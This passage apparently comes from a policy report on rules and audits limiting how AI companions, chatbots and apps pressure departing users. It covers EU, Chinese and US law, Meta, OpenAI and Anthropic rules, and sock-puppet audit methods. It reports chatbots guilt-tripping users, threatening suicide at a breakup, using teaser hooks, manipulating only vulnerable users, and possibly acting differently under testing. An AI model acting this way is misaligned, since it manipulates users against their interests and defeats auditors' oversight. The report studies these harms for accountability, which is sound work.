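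3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The curiosity hook might pass the first three steps but would almost certainly fail the fourth, because it took only about 82 seconds of people's time per goodbye. A regulator could add up the harm over a thousand such evenings, but would then have to prove how much the hook contributed to it. A companion that threatens suicide when its user wants to break up is a much stronger case.

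The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to learned policies, because a system may learn to plead without anyone wanting it to. The second step partly addresses this problem by covering effects as well as aims. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it.

Article 5 also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The list doesn't include loneliness, which is probably the most relevant vulnerability for a companion app.

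The clearest exit rule is in the draft measures on humanlike AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China released for comment in December 2025. Providers of emotional companionship would have to offer an easy way to exit, not obstruct users who want to leave, and stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit by button or keyword. The draft would also require a pop-up suggesting a pause after two hours of continuous use and forbid providers from making dependence a design goal. A final text may word these duties differently.

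The Chinese draft restricts what the service does after an exit request, whatever emotion its reply expresses, so an inspector can type "goodbye" and see whether the chatbot stops. Washington's clause requires someone to decide whether a sentence simulates loneliness. The curiosity hook would fail the Chinese test, as would a crisis referral sent after the goodbye, unless the rules made an exception for it.

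### Seven calls in seven days

A ban on tactics leaves frequency alone. The best-developed legal limit on frequency comes from American debt collection, where the incentive to keep pressing is obvious. Regulation F, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued under an older statute, has applied since November 2021. Its limit on telephone calls has two parts:

- A collector who calls more than seven times within seven days about a particular debt is presumed to be harassing the person.
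- The same presumption applies if the collector calls again within seven days after speaking to the person about the debt.

Unanswered calls generally count toward the limit, so a collector can't call more often because the debtor doesn't pick up. The second part of the rule makes the collector wait after a conversation. If they speak on a Monday, the collector can't call about that debt again until the following Monday.

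The Bureau first proposed a fixed limit but chose a presumption instead because circumstances vary. A collector who makes only five calls can still break the law, for instance by placing them in rapid succession or after the person has asked for no more. It may also be possible to justify nine calls. One recognised justification is that an urgent call gave the debtor a chance to avoid a demonstrably bad outcome that was outside the collector's control.

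That proviso would be useful for apps. Duolingo's "save" notifications warn learners that they are about to lose a streak, but Duolingo invented the streak and decides when it ends. Under the debt-collection logic, a company couldn't justify extra messages by pointing to a penalty that it controls.

If the limit of seven a week applied to app reminders, three of Ana's four schedules would pass. The constant schedule would just pass, with exactly seven messages a week. The schedule with rising frequency would fail badly, since it reaches 21 messages in the second week. The back-off schedule would pass easily, as would the one with the sharpening tone, because the limit doesn't cover wording.

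Regulation F's weekly cap covers calls but not emails or texts, though each of those must offer a simple way to opt out. The cap also applies to each debt separately, so someone with three debts can get 21 calls a week without triggering the presumption of a violation. An app company could get around a similar rule by counting its lessons, friends and special offers as separate subjects. A cap on notifications should therefore cover everything one provider sends to one person.

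Once a person asks in writing for contact to end, a debt collector may send little more than a confirmation or notice of a specific legal step. American law similarly requires senders of marketing email to honour an opt-out within ten business days. Neither rule covers an ordinary push notification from an app.

The comparison with debt collectors is awkward for companies that send more than seven notifications, because a learner who has stopped studying French owes the app nothing, while a debt collector is pursuing money that someone may really owe. Seven may still be the wrong number for apps, since a call about a debt is more frightening than a notification from a language app.

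### Quiet hours for minors

New York and California have tried to limit when notifications arrive. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, forbids platforms with "addictive feeds" from sending minors notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The limit takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general adopts final rules. Her office proposed rules in September 2025, so the limit was not in effect that year.

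California's SB 976, also from 2024, covers the same night hours and adds school hours, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays between September and May. A federal judge blocked these notification limits on December 31, 2024, the day before they were due to start. The judge found that they probably violated the First Amendment, partly because they left many other apps free to send notifications at the same times. In September 2025, an appeals court let most of the law's restrictions on feeds proceed but left the notification limits blocked.

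Quiet hours don't limit the number of messages, so a platform could hold them all and deliver them at 6:01 a.m. They are also more lenient than debt collection law, which presumes that calls after 9 p.m. are inconvenient. Duolingo reportedly sends a streak warning at 10 p.m., an hour after that cutoff.

The Californian case suggests that a cap on notifications modelled on Regulation F could be hard to defend in court, because American courts treat notifications as speech. A rule that lets recipients stop notifications would probably be easier to defend. In 1970 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a mailer to stop sending them advertisements they found offensive, on the principle that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient.

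### What companies must tell users

Most disclosure duties for chatbots concern whether the user is talking to a machine.

| Law | What users must learn | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington HB 2225 | The chatbot isn't human | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | The same | When a reasonable person would think it was human, and every three hours for minors, with a reminder to take a break |
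| California SB 243 | The same | When a reasonable person would be misled, and every three hours for minors, with a reminder to take a break |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | They are dealing with an AI system | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| DSA, Article 27 | The main criteria by which a platform recommends content | In its terms and conditions |

None of these duties requires a provider to say how far its system will go to keep someone.

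Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) comes nearest to requiring disclosure of an escalation policy, because it covers the rule a system follows as well as its identity. A platform must explain which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why. But it could comply by stating that recent activity affects what it recommends, without saying whether inactive users get more notifications or at what point the notifications stop. It is also unclear whether the Act treats a model that picks push notifications as a recommender system.

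The three state laws do require operators to publish one kind of protocol, for responding to suicidal thoughts. In Oregon this protocol must include an escalation step. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the chatbot refers them to a crisis line, the operator must have a plan for "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define the phrase, so operators can't be sure how active they are supposed to be. Still, Oregon will require companies to publish what their chatbots do when a first response doesn't work. A legislature could require the same for goodbyes, where the provider has more to gain from pressing users to stay and less excuse for keeping the steps secret.

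A company that voluntarily publishes a ceiling takes on legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception, so an app that promises at most two reminders and sends five is easier to pursue than a rival that promises nothing. This risk makes a published ceiling more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to stay vague until the law requires everyone to publish one.

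### The case against TikTok

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates. The European Commission is relying on these duties in its case against TikTok. On February 6, 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design breaches the Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users.

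A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, cites a report that ByteDance hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them.

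The case is still open ten months later. On November 6 the Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time about "rabbit holes" of similar videos on subjects such as weight loss and sadness. Regulators want TikTok to stop basing recommendations on viewing time and to give more weight to the preferences users explicitly state, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). TikTok rejected these findings too, and can respond before the Commission decides.

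The November demand could do more to limit learned escalation than a ban on a particular feature, because a model that isn't trained on viewing time is less likely to learn ways of keeping people watching. An official described the investigation as "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). But neither set of findings, as announced, depends on whether TikTok presses harder on users who are withdrawing. A platform could also stop training on viewing time and still train its notifications on return visits.

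American courts have begun to address similar questions in negligence cases. A jury found two large social media companies liable for designing addictive platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The European Parliament's research staff (Members' Research Service, 2026) call the sum insignificant for companies of that size but think the precedent could influence design.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

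On November 11, 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive on unfair practices and close several of the gaps in Article 25. Article 10 of the proposal uses nearly the same words as Article 25 but applies to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover language apps and companion apps as well as platforms. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements.

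The proposal also contains a blacklist of designs that would always count as unfair, so regulators wouldn't have to prove harm each time. A day before publication, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese press summary of the leaked draft, listed ten of them. They include repeatedly asking people to change a decision, making cancellation clearly harder than signing up, and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Repeated requests, now an example in Article 25, would be banned outright. The rule on cancellation would cover obstacles like those in Amazon's Prime process, over which the company settled in the United States.

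*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that services would also have to let adults disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that foreseeably do so. In the leaked draft, these features included streaks, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people interacting. It isn't obvious whether a reminder to an inactive learner would count as unrelated to her activity, since "You haven't practised for a week" refers to her lack of it.

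In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Dong and colleagues' finding that teenagers put little effort into notification settings supports this argument. A switch that is on by default will mostly help people who already know they have a problem.

Article 29 of the proposal would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). An app that let a user turn off streaks and then pestered her to turn them back on could break both this article and the blacklist.

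Critics from the other side reject the category itself. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls addictive design "made-up" because social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and asks whether books and television would count as well. This is a fair objection to a rule that depends on the word "compulsive", but it barely affects the ban on repeated requests, since a regulator can establish without diagnosing anyone that an app asked five times after a refusal.

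None of the provisions in these accounts would make a company disclose its ceiling. The Commission could later add patterns to the blacklist without new legislation, so it could ban some forms of escalation by name, but users would learn from the blacklist only what a company may not do. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the Act, the German government objected in October to replacing the directive with a regulation, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

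## What limits have companies set for their own assistants?

Several companies have written rules about how far their assistants may go to hold a user's attention. For each rule, it matters what triggers contact, how much contact is allowed, when contact stops, and whether the company told its users. Meta's rule for chatbots that message users first is probably the most exact, but the public learned of it from a leak.

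### Meta's single follow-up

In July 2025 Business Insider reported, based on leaked guidelines from the data-labelling contractor Alignerr, that Meta was training the custom chatbots people build in its AI Studio to message users unprompted. A film bot called the Maestro of Movie Magic, for example, might ask whether someone had found any new soundtracks. The project's stated purpose, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, was to help "improve re-engagement and user retention".

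A bot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up and had to stop if the user ignored it. The tone had to stay positive, and the bot had to avoid sensitive subjects unless the user had raised them. This is the opposite of an escalation policy, since contact ends after one unanswered message, compared with four under Ana's back-off schedule.

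Reports of the 14-day condition differ slightly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), the user must have sent the five messages in the last 14 days. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, the follow-up must also arrive within 14 days of the user starting the conversation. Suppose someone chats with a bot every day in June and then stops. Under the first version, the bot could still message her in early July. Under the second, the window may have closed in mid-June, unless each day's chat counts as a new conversation.

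The limit also seems to apply to each bot rather than each user, so someone who had sent five messages to each of six characters could get six follow-ups in a fortnight. The reports explain what happens if the user doesn't reply, but not what happens if the user replies with something like "not now", which a simple program might treat as renewed interest.

Meta confirmed the test and its main conditions to reporters, but The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* notes that the company declined to tell Business Insider which features were already public. None of these reports mentions a notice inside the apps. A user who got a follow-up would have had to read the technology news to know that no second one was coming, although Meta could have told her in one line under the message. Meta doesn't seem to have announced since then whether the feature left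 testing or whether it kept the limit, and no outsider seems to have published a check.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version forbids the model to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers" as a goal of its own (OpenAI, 2025). In the accompanying example, a user with little money asks about upgrading, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. A section added that month discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users and the developers who build apps on the model cannot override either rule.

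OpenAI's commitment about training is the most relevant to escalation. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

That is a general aim, and an outsider can't check it without deciding which minutes were beneficial and seeing what the company rewarded in training. Anyone with a transcript could test a limit such as "after a goodbye, the model asks no further questions".

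The rule against upselling also lets app makers use the model to sell, because it protects users only from the sales interests of model providers. In another of the Spec's examples, a shop tells its chatbot to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and the model complies. A companion app could presumably have the model offer a discount to someone who is cancelling. The model should not follow an instruction to plead with that person, because pleading conflicts with the section on emotional reliance.

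OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". This reasoning is reasonable for restrictions that users notice on the first day, but it works badly for an undisclosed escalation policy because people can't choose between two apps based on limits they can't see.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority fundamentally the same and the red lines unchanged. Those red lines include a promise not to let anyone use the models to manipulate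 people or undermine human autonomy.

In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model may raise things the user could regret, but its guess about what someone would choose on reflection doesn't count as that person's choice. OpenAI's example is an angry email, but the reasoning also applies well to goodbyes. A model that predicts someone will regret logging off could mention why, and would then have to let them go. However, OpenAI added the new guidance on human agency as defaults, which developers can generally override with their own instructions.

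OpenAI has written much more exact limits for agents, models that carry out tasks such as booking a trip. Under the 2025 Spec, an agent and its user must agree on which goals it may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must ask for approval. Every agreement must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new agreement. The Spec suggests a record with fields for the latest time and the maximum cost. An assistant that sends reminders could use the same record with an added field for the maximum number of messages.

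### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), relies less on rules and more on character and judgment. It asks the model to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while also caring that the person has other support.

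The constitution comes closer to a firm limit on manipulation. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict and customise it, but they can't have it manipulate users against their interests by creating false urgency, exploiting emotions or making threats. A suicide threat at a breakup, like the one Chen and Hiniker documented, would clearly violate this. The curiosity hook is a harder case, since a chatbot that really does have one more thing to say isn't lying.

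Another passage resembles the publicity test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. But this test applies to the model's own conduct in a conversation and doesn't require a company to disclose its notification schedule.

In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise Anthropic for leaving ethical terms undefined and recommend tying them to human rights law. That might settle what counts as manipulation, but it wouldn't establish how many times an assistant may ask a user to stay. Defenders of the constitution can reply that a fixed limit would sometimes be wrong, most obviously when the user is in danger. That is a good reason to make an exception in a crisis, but not to leave ordinary conversations without a limit.

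### Did the models follow the rules?

The best evidence about OpenAI's practice is a correction it made to GPT-5.3 Instant. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the model on March 16, 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". ChatGPT had evidently been ending some answers with a mild version of the hook that kept people longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, though not necessarily after a goodbye. OpenAI didn't publish how common these teasers were before or after the update.

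This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitment on time-on-site. Thirteen days earlier, it had updated the same model to produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" that interrupt a conversation, and the teasers may have been a side effect, although the notes don't connect the two. The company acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and it treats such cases as serious bugs. The Spec also usually describes the models OpenAI expects to have up to three months later, so a user can't tell whether a particular line applies to today's ChatGPT or a future version.

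*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's published test suite as a measure of how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, a small part of which comes from judging older models by newer rules. The suite covers as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples, so it is better suited to testing a simple rule than a pattern that might appear only when a user says goodbye for the third time.

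Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals", and some outside evidence supports this. Huang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, released about two weeks after the constitution, on difficult cases they had chosen, and found engagement hooks in more than a third of the relevant checks. They used their own definition of a hook, so the result shows that the model fell somewhat short of the aim but doesn't measure how often it broke Anthropic's rules.

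### Break reminders and requested messages

Some limits are built into the product around the model. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, as part of a redesign that it described as not maximising engagement or clicks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink*. The suggestion appears as a question in a small window, which the user can dismiss with one tap. OpenAI didn't announce how long a session must last before the window appears, whereas the state laws that require reminders for minors specify an interval.

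A break reminder appears after a long session, not when a user tries to leave, so it doesn't limit what the chatbot writes after a goodbye. The Spec covers the model but not the whole product, so a pop-up could suggest a break just above a reply that ends with a teaser.

Assistants can also send messages that the user has requested. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, introduced in January 2025, run at times the user chooses, with at most ten active tasks at launch. Pulse, which followed that September, prepares one set of updates a day and can be turned off. Users of both know what triggers the messages and roughly the maximum number they can receive, because they set these terms or can see them. However, someone who asked for a daily briefing in January may have lost interest by March without cancelling it, and a rule that stops messages when earlier ones go unread would address this.

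### Apple's and Google's rules for other companies' apps

App makers also have to follow rules set by the companies that control the phones. On an iPhone, an app can show the system's request for notification permission only once. Since Android 13, released in 2022, Android apps have needed permission too, and after two refusals the system stops showing the request. After that, an app on either system can still nag people with its own screen, but they have to go to the settings to allow notifications.

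Apple's review guidelines forbid promotional notifications unless users have explicitly opted in and can opt out within the app. Apple can withdraw the notification service from developers who abuse it. But the guidelines set no daily maximum, and "It's time for your French lesson" probably isn't a promotion, so all four of Ana's schedules would be allowed. Apple itself drew complaints in June 2025, when its Wallet app sent iPhone users an advertisement for Apple's film *F1*. Critics pointed out that Apple requires other developers to get users' consent before sending promotions.

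Google has a rule for Android apps that is closer to a real stop rule. If a user doesn't interact with an app for a few months, recent versions of Android hibernate the app, which stops it from receiving push notifications. Dismissing a notification doesn't count as interacting. The app maker can't lift this limit, but the user can exempt an app.

The rule would help Ana, but late. If hibernation began after 90 days, she would already have received 177 notifications and 83 emails under the schedule with rising frequency, and the emails would continue.

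| Rule | What triggers contact | Ceiling | Stop rule | Did users know? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's test | Five messages to a bot within 14 days | One follow-up, apparently per bot | One ignored message | Only through the press |
| ChatGPT's break reminders | A long session | Not announced | None announced | Yes, but not the timing |
| Model Spec and Claude's constitution | Mostly the user's own messages | General aims, no number | General aims, no number | Yes, in long public documents |
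| Apple's notification rules | The app's choice, with permission | No daily number | The user switches them off | At the permission request |
| Google's notification rules | The app's choice, with permission | No daily number | The same, or months without use | At the permission request, except for hibernation |

### Why hold back, and why not?

Facebook's year-long experiment suggests that fewer, better notifications can eventually raise usage, and an assistant that annoys people may lose permission to contact them. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, thought Meta's messages could be very powerful if the company got their quality, frequency and relevance right, but that they risked seeming annoying and intrusive.

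Whether a hook makes money also depends on how the company charges. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent to answer. If a hook draws out 300 extra messages, the company loses $3, unless the hook also makes her less likely to cancel. If she uses a free version whose advertisements earn two cents a message, the same 300 messages earn the company $3 after costs. These figures are invented, but the shift from loss to profit is relevant to OpenAI, which began testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest tiers in early 2026.

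Competition also discourages strict limits. When Meta tested its follow-ups, Character.AI and Replika were already experimenting with chatbots that contacted users first. Meta expected generative AI to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue in 2025 and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035, and it could hardly approach the larger figure if people tried its chatbots once and didn't return. A company that stops after one message while its rivals send five immediately loses some visits. It can win them back through a reputation for restraint, but only if users know about the limit, and Meta never advertised its limit.

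## How can an outsider find out how far a system will go?

An escalation policy determines how a system responds to what a user does. A screenshot or a single reply shows at most one of these responses. To find the others, an auditor has to deliberately withdraw from the system in several different ways and record what it does over the following weeks.

The auditor also needs accounts that are still active, for comparison. If messages become more frequent in a user's second silent week, the company may have started a campaign for everybody that week.

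### Matched accounts, different exits

An account that researchers control and present as an ordinary user is called a *sock puppet*. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) contrasts audits of this kind with crowdsourced ones, which rely on human participants. Most sock-puppet audits examine what a platform recommends. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), for example, mentions a study with 120 accounts on X during the 2024 US election. An audit of how a companion app treats departing users could use the same method:

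1. *Fix the rules.* The auditor writes down the scoring scale, the length of the audit and the definition of escalation before creating any accounts.
2. *Build the same history.* Eighty accounts send the same messages to the same character every day for two weeks.
3. *Check the match.* The auditor compares how the app treats the accounts in the second week and sets aside any that differ clearly from the rest.
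4. *Assign the exits at random.* Twenty accounts stay active and 20 go silent. Another 20 say goodbye three times in one conversation and then go silent, so comparing them with the silent group shows what the goodbyes added. The last 20 begin deleting the account, and half of them turn back at the final screen.
5. *Stick to the script.* The three goodbyes go out whatever the chatbot replies, because an auditor who improvises will treat some accounts differently from others.
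6. *Record everything for 60 days.* This includes notifications, emails, texts, offers and every screen between the user and the exit. A log of the chat alone would miss any pressure that moves to the phone's notifications.
7. *Score blind.* The scorers see the messages in random order, without the group or the date, since they might otherwise expect later messages to be harsher.

Starting the withdrawals on different dates also helps. If pressure rises ten days after each account's last visit, a holiday campaign can't explain it.

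Building identical histories is the hardest part. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did it on TikTok by recording the data one account's app sent while it watched videos, altering the data to look as if it came from a new account, and sending it again. To check these "clones", they fetched the next 200 recommendations for the original account, four clones and three fresh accounts, without registering any views. The clones got about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than the fresh accounts. An auditor can't copy a chatbot relationship this exactly, because a chatbot's replies to the same messages vary.

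Other TikTok audits show what the checks involve. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) gave 25 accounts a political leaning, checked whether TikTok's recommendations reflected it, and excluded accounts that still failed after retraining. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) connected its accounts through home internet addresses in the United States, matched the language and time zone, and tested the set-up on several bot detectors. The time zone is especially important for notifications, since a wrong one could make an evening reminder arrive at night.

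### A fixed scale

The scorers need a scale that doesn't change during the audit. This scale covers the six dimensions of intensity and keeps the emotional pressure scores from Ana's 14 days of silence.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | No messages | Up to one a day | Two or three a day | More than three a day |
| Channels | None | One | Two | Three or more |
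| Emotional pressure | Plain wording | Mentions a loss | Expresses hurt or sadness | Blames, threatens or refuses to let go |
| Personalisation | Same text for everyone | Name or streak | Past activity or chats | Sensitive details, such as health |
| Rewards | None | Points or in-app currency | Discount | Discount that is about to expire |
| Obstacles | Exit works at once | One extra screen | Several extra screens | Exit fails or starts again |

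The numbers are only ranks, so the auditor should report six separate sequences. The auditor should also quote the harshest messages, because a threat of self-harm and a reproach from a cartoon owl both score 3 for emotional pressure, although the threat is much more severe.

Here are invented scores for emotional pressure in four apps, each with a silent group and an active one.

| App | Group | Before the silence | Days 1–7 | Days 8–14 |
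| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Silent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A | Active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Silent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Active | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Silent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Active | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | Silent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | Active | 1 | 2 | 3 |

App A escalates, B applies constant pressure and C backs off. D became harsher with everyone, which may be objectionable but isn't a response to withdrawal. A silent user's screenshot from the first week would show a 2 in A, B and D. Even two weeks of records from silent users wouldn't be enough to tell A from D.

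To compare the two groups, the auditor would subtract the change in the active group from the change in the silent group. For A this gives (3 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 2, for B 0, for C −2 and for D 0. Only the sign of the result means much. The auditor would repeat the calculation for each dimension, because an app could soften its tone while adding a second channel.

### How TikTok's feed responds to "Not Interested"

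No published audit seems to have applied this full design to an app's notifications or goodbyes. In the closest study, Kaplan and colleagues tested what TikTok does when a user withdraws from a topic. They ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, an account watched every video on its topic and skipped the rest. Videos on that topic soon made up 38% to 44.5% of its feed, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything.

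Clones of the trained accounts then signalled that they had lost interest. In a preliminary test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested", a button that users reach through the share menu or a long press.

In the last phase, some accounts began watching their old topic again. In all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs, those that had previously only skipped the topic were shown significantly more videos about it than accounts that kept skipping. This happened less often for accounts that had used "Not Interested".

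On this narrow question, TikTok's feed shows fewer of the videos a user rejects, and fewer still after a clearer signal. The return of those videos is weaker evidence of pressure than it may appear, because the accounts had started watching again and the feed was partly responding to that. None of the accounts tried to leave TikTok, so the study can't show how the app treats people who do.

### Three hundred goodbyes without a breach

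Checking a ceiling is a different task from detecting a rise. Suppose a companion app promises never to plead after a second goodbye, and an auditor tries it 300 times without seeing a breach. If the true breach rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%. If it were 1% or more, at least 95 out of 100 audits like this would have found a breach. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

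| Independent trials, no breach | Breach rate is probably below |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 breaches a day on an app that handles a million second goodbyes daily. If the true rate were 0.2%, the auditor would have a 55% chance of seeing no breaches in 300 trials. Disproving a promise of "never" is much easier, since it takes only one clear breach.

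The 1% limit depends on the 300 goodbyes being independent. They may not be if the auditor collects them from 30 accounts, ten from each. If the app assigns each account to one version of its policy and keeps it there, the ten goodbyes from that account mostly repeat one observation. In the worst case, the auditor has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

A/B tests can hide a harsher policy from an outsider who checks too few accounts. If a company is trying the policy on 2% of accounts, there is a 55% chance that none of 30 test accounts will receive it. With 300 separate accounts, that chance falls to about 0.2%, so testing many accounts once is better than testing a few accounts often.

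Testing more accounts doesn't solve the problem of personalisation. The 1% limit holds only for users who resemble the test accounts, and a two-week-old account is unlike that of someone who has paid for a companion for two years. Williams and Carroll found that a model can learn to manipulate only vulnerable users, so an auditor who never simulates such users could run 3,000 clean trials and learn nothing about how the app behaves with them. A chatbot may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

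Any result can become outdated when the system is updated. If the 300 trials span three versions of a model, only the last 100 apply to the current one, and the limit for that version is 3%. Engineers can also change a policy without releasing a new model. At ByteDance, for example, they can adjust the penalty for losing a user's notification permission.

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested how well older audit findings held up. In early 2025 they repeated sock-puppet audits done more than three and a half years earlier. They ran accounts in pairs, one as a control, through four sessions of 250 videos about a day apart. In one scenario both accounts behaved identically, which showed how much two feeds differ by chance. The earlier audits had found that following other accounts influenced recommendations most, but the repeat found that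 watching videos did. Some conclusions changed completely depending on the measure used. The repeat took about nine person-months of work over five months.

Researchers who ran bots on TikTok used the right of access in the EU's data protection law to request the data it held on them. The data suggested that TikTok's recommender had ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. Similar treatment of test accounts could ruin an audit of escalation. If an app has classified an account as a bot and stopped trying to get its attention, the auditor may mistake the resulting silence for back-off.

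### Can people or models recognise a guilt trip?

Counting messages is easy, but someone has to judge their tone. In the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues, agreement between the two coders ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the apps, where 1 is perfect agreement. The analysis included only replies on which both coders agreed. The coders were also authors who had developed the six categories, so newcomers with the same instructions would probably agree less often.

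Language models cost less than human raters and judge simple questions well. Kaplan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether a video was about cooking, fitness or betting, and it matched the majority of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time. Manipulation is harder to judge: when Smith and colleagues tried to identify manipulative tactics from text alone, their results hardly agreed with those of human annotators.

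A model judge that makes many individual mistakes can still rank systems well. When Huang and colleagues replaced the main judge in their EUDAIMONIA benchmark with either of two others, the order of the 26 models barely changed (rank correlation of at least 0.96), even though one of those judges had often disagreed with people about engagement hooks. A judge that is too strict with every model leaves the order intact. Ranking apps is therefore a safer use of model judges than deciding whether one app has broken its promise.

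The judge model's errors also affect the calculation for a ceiling. If the judge notices only 80% of real breaches, 300 trials without an alarm put the breach rate below about 1.25% instead of 1%. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, the auditor will get about six false alarms in 300 trials. People should read everything the judge flags and a random sample of what it passes.

### What companies can see and outsiders can't

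Test accounts show what a system does under conditions the auditor controls. Other evidence answers different questions.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test accounts | Whether withdrawal causes the pressure to rise | How the system treats people with long, real histories |
| Data donated by users | What happened to real people over months or years | Whether their withdrawal caused it, or how typical they are |
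| Internal logs and experiments | How the system treats everyone, including the most heavily contacted users | Anything the company didn't log or test |
| Objectives and training rewards | What the system has a reason to learn | What it actually learned |

Data donated by users is the best check on whether the test accounts were realistic. Users in the EU can request the data a company holds about them and pass it to researchers. If donors who had used an app for years received messages that no test account got, the audit missed part of the policy. But people who donate data may be unusually angry with the app, and those who deleted their accounts may have nothing left to donate. The download may also omit the text of notifications, in which case researchers would need volunteers to log them as they arrive.

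Internal experiments are stronger evidence about cause than anything an outsider can produce, because the company can change the policy for millions of real users chosen at random. Twitter's tests, for instance, showed the effect of raising the daily cap. Internal experiments may also be evidence of what a company knew. If a test showed that a sadder reminder led more people to switch off notifications, and the company kept the reminder anyway, it could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen the harm.

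Inspecting a system's objective can reveal a risk before any user encounters it. But the objective alone isn't enough to show that an app behaves badly. Chai had trained chatbots to prolong conversations and still did better in the farewell audit than most of its rivals. A reviewer can use the objective to choose which situations to test first.

### Europe's compulsory audits

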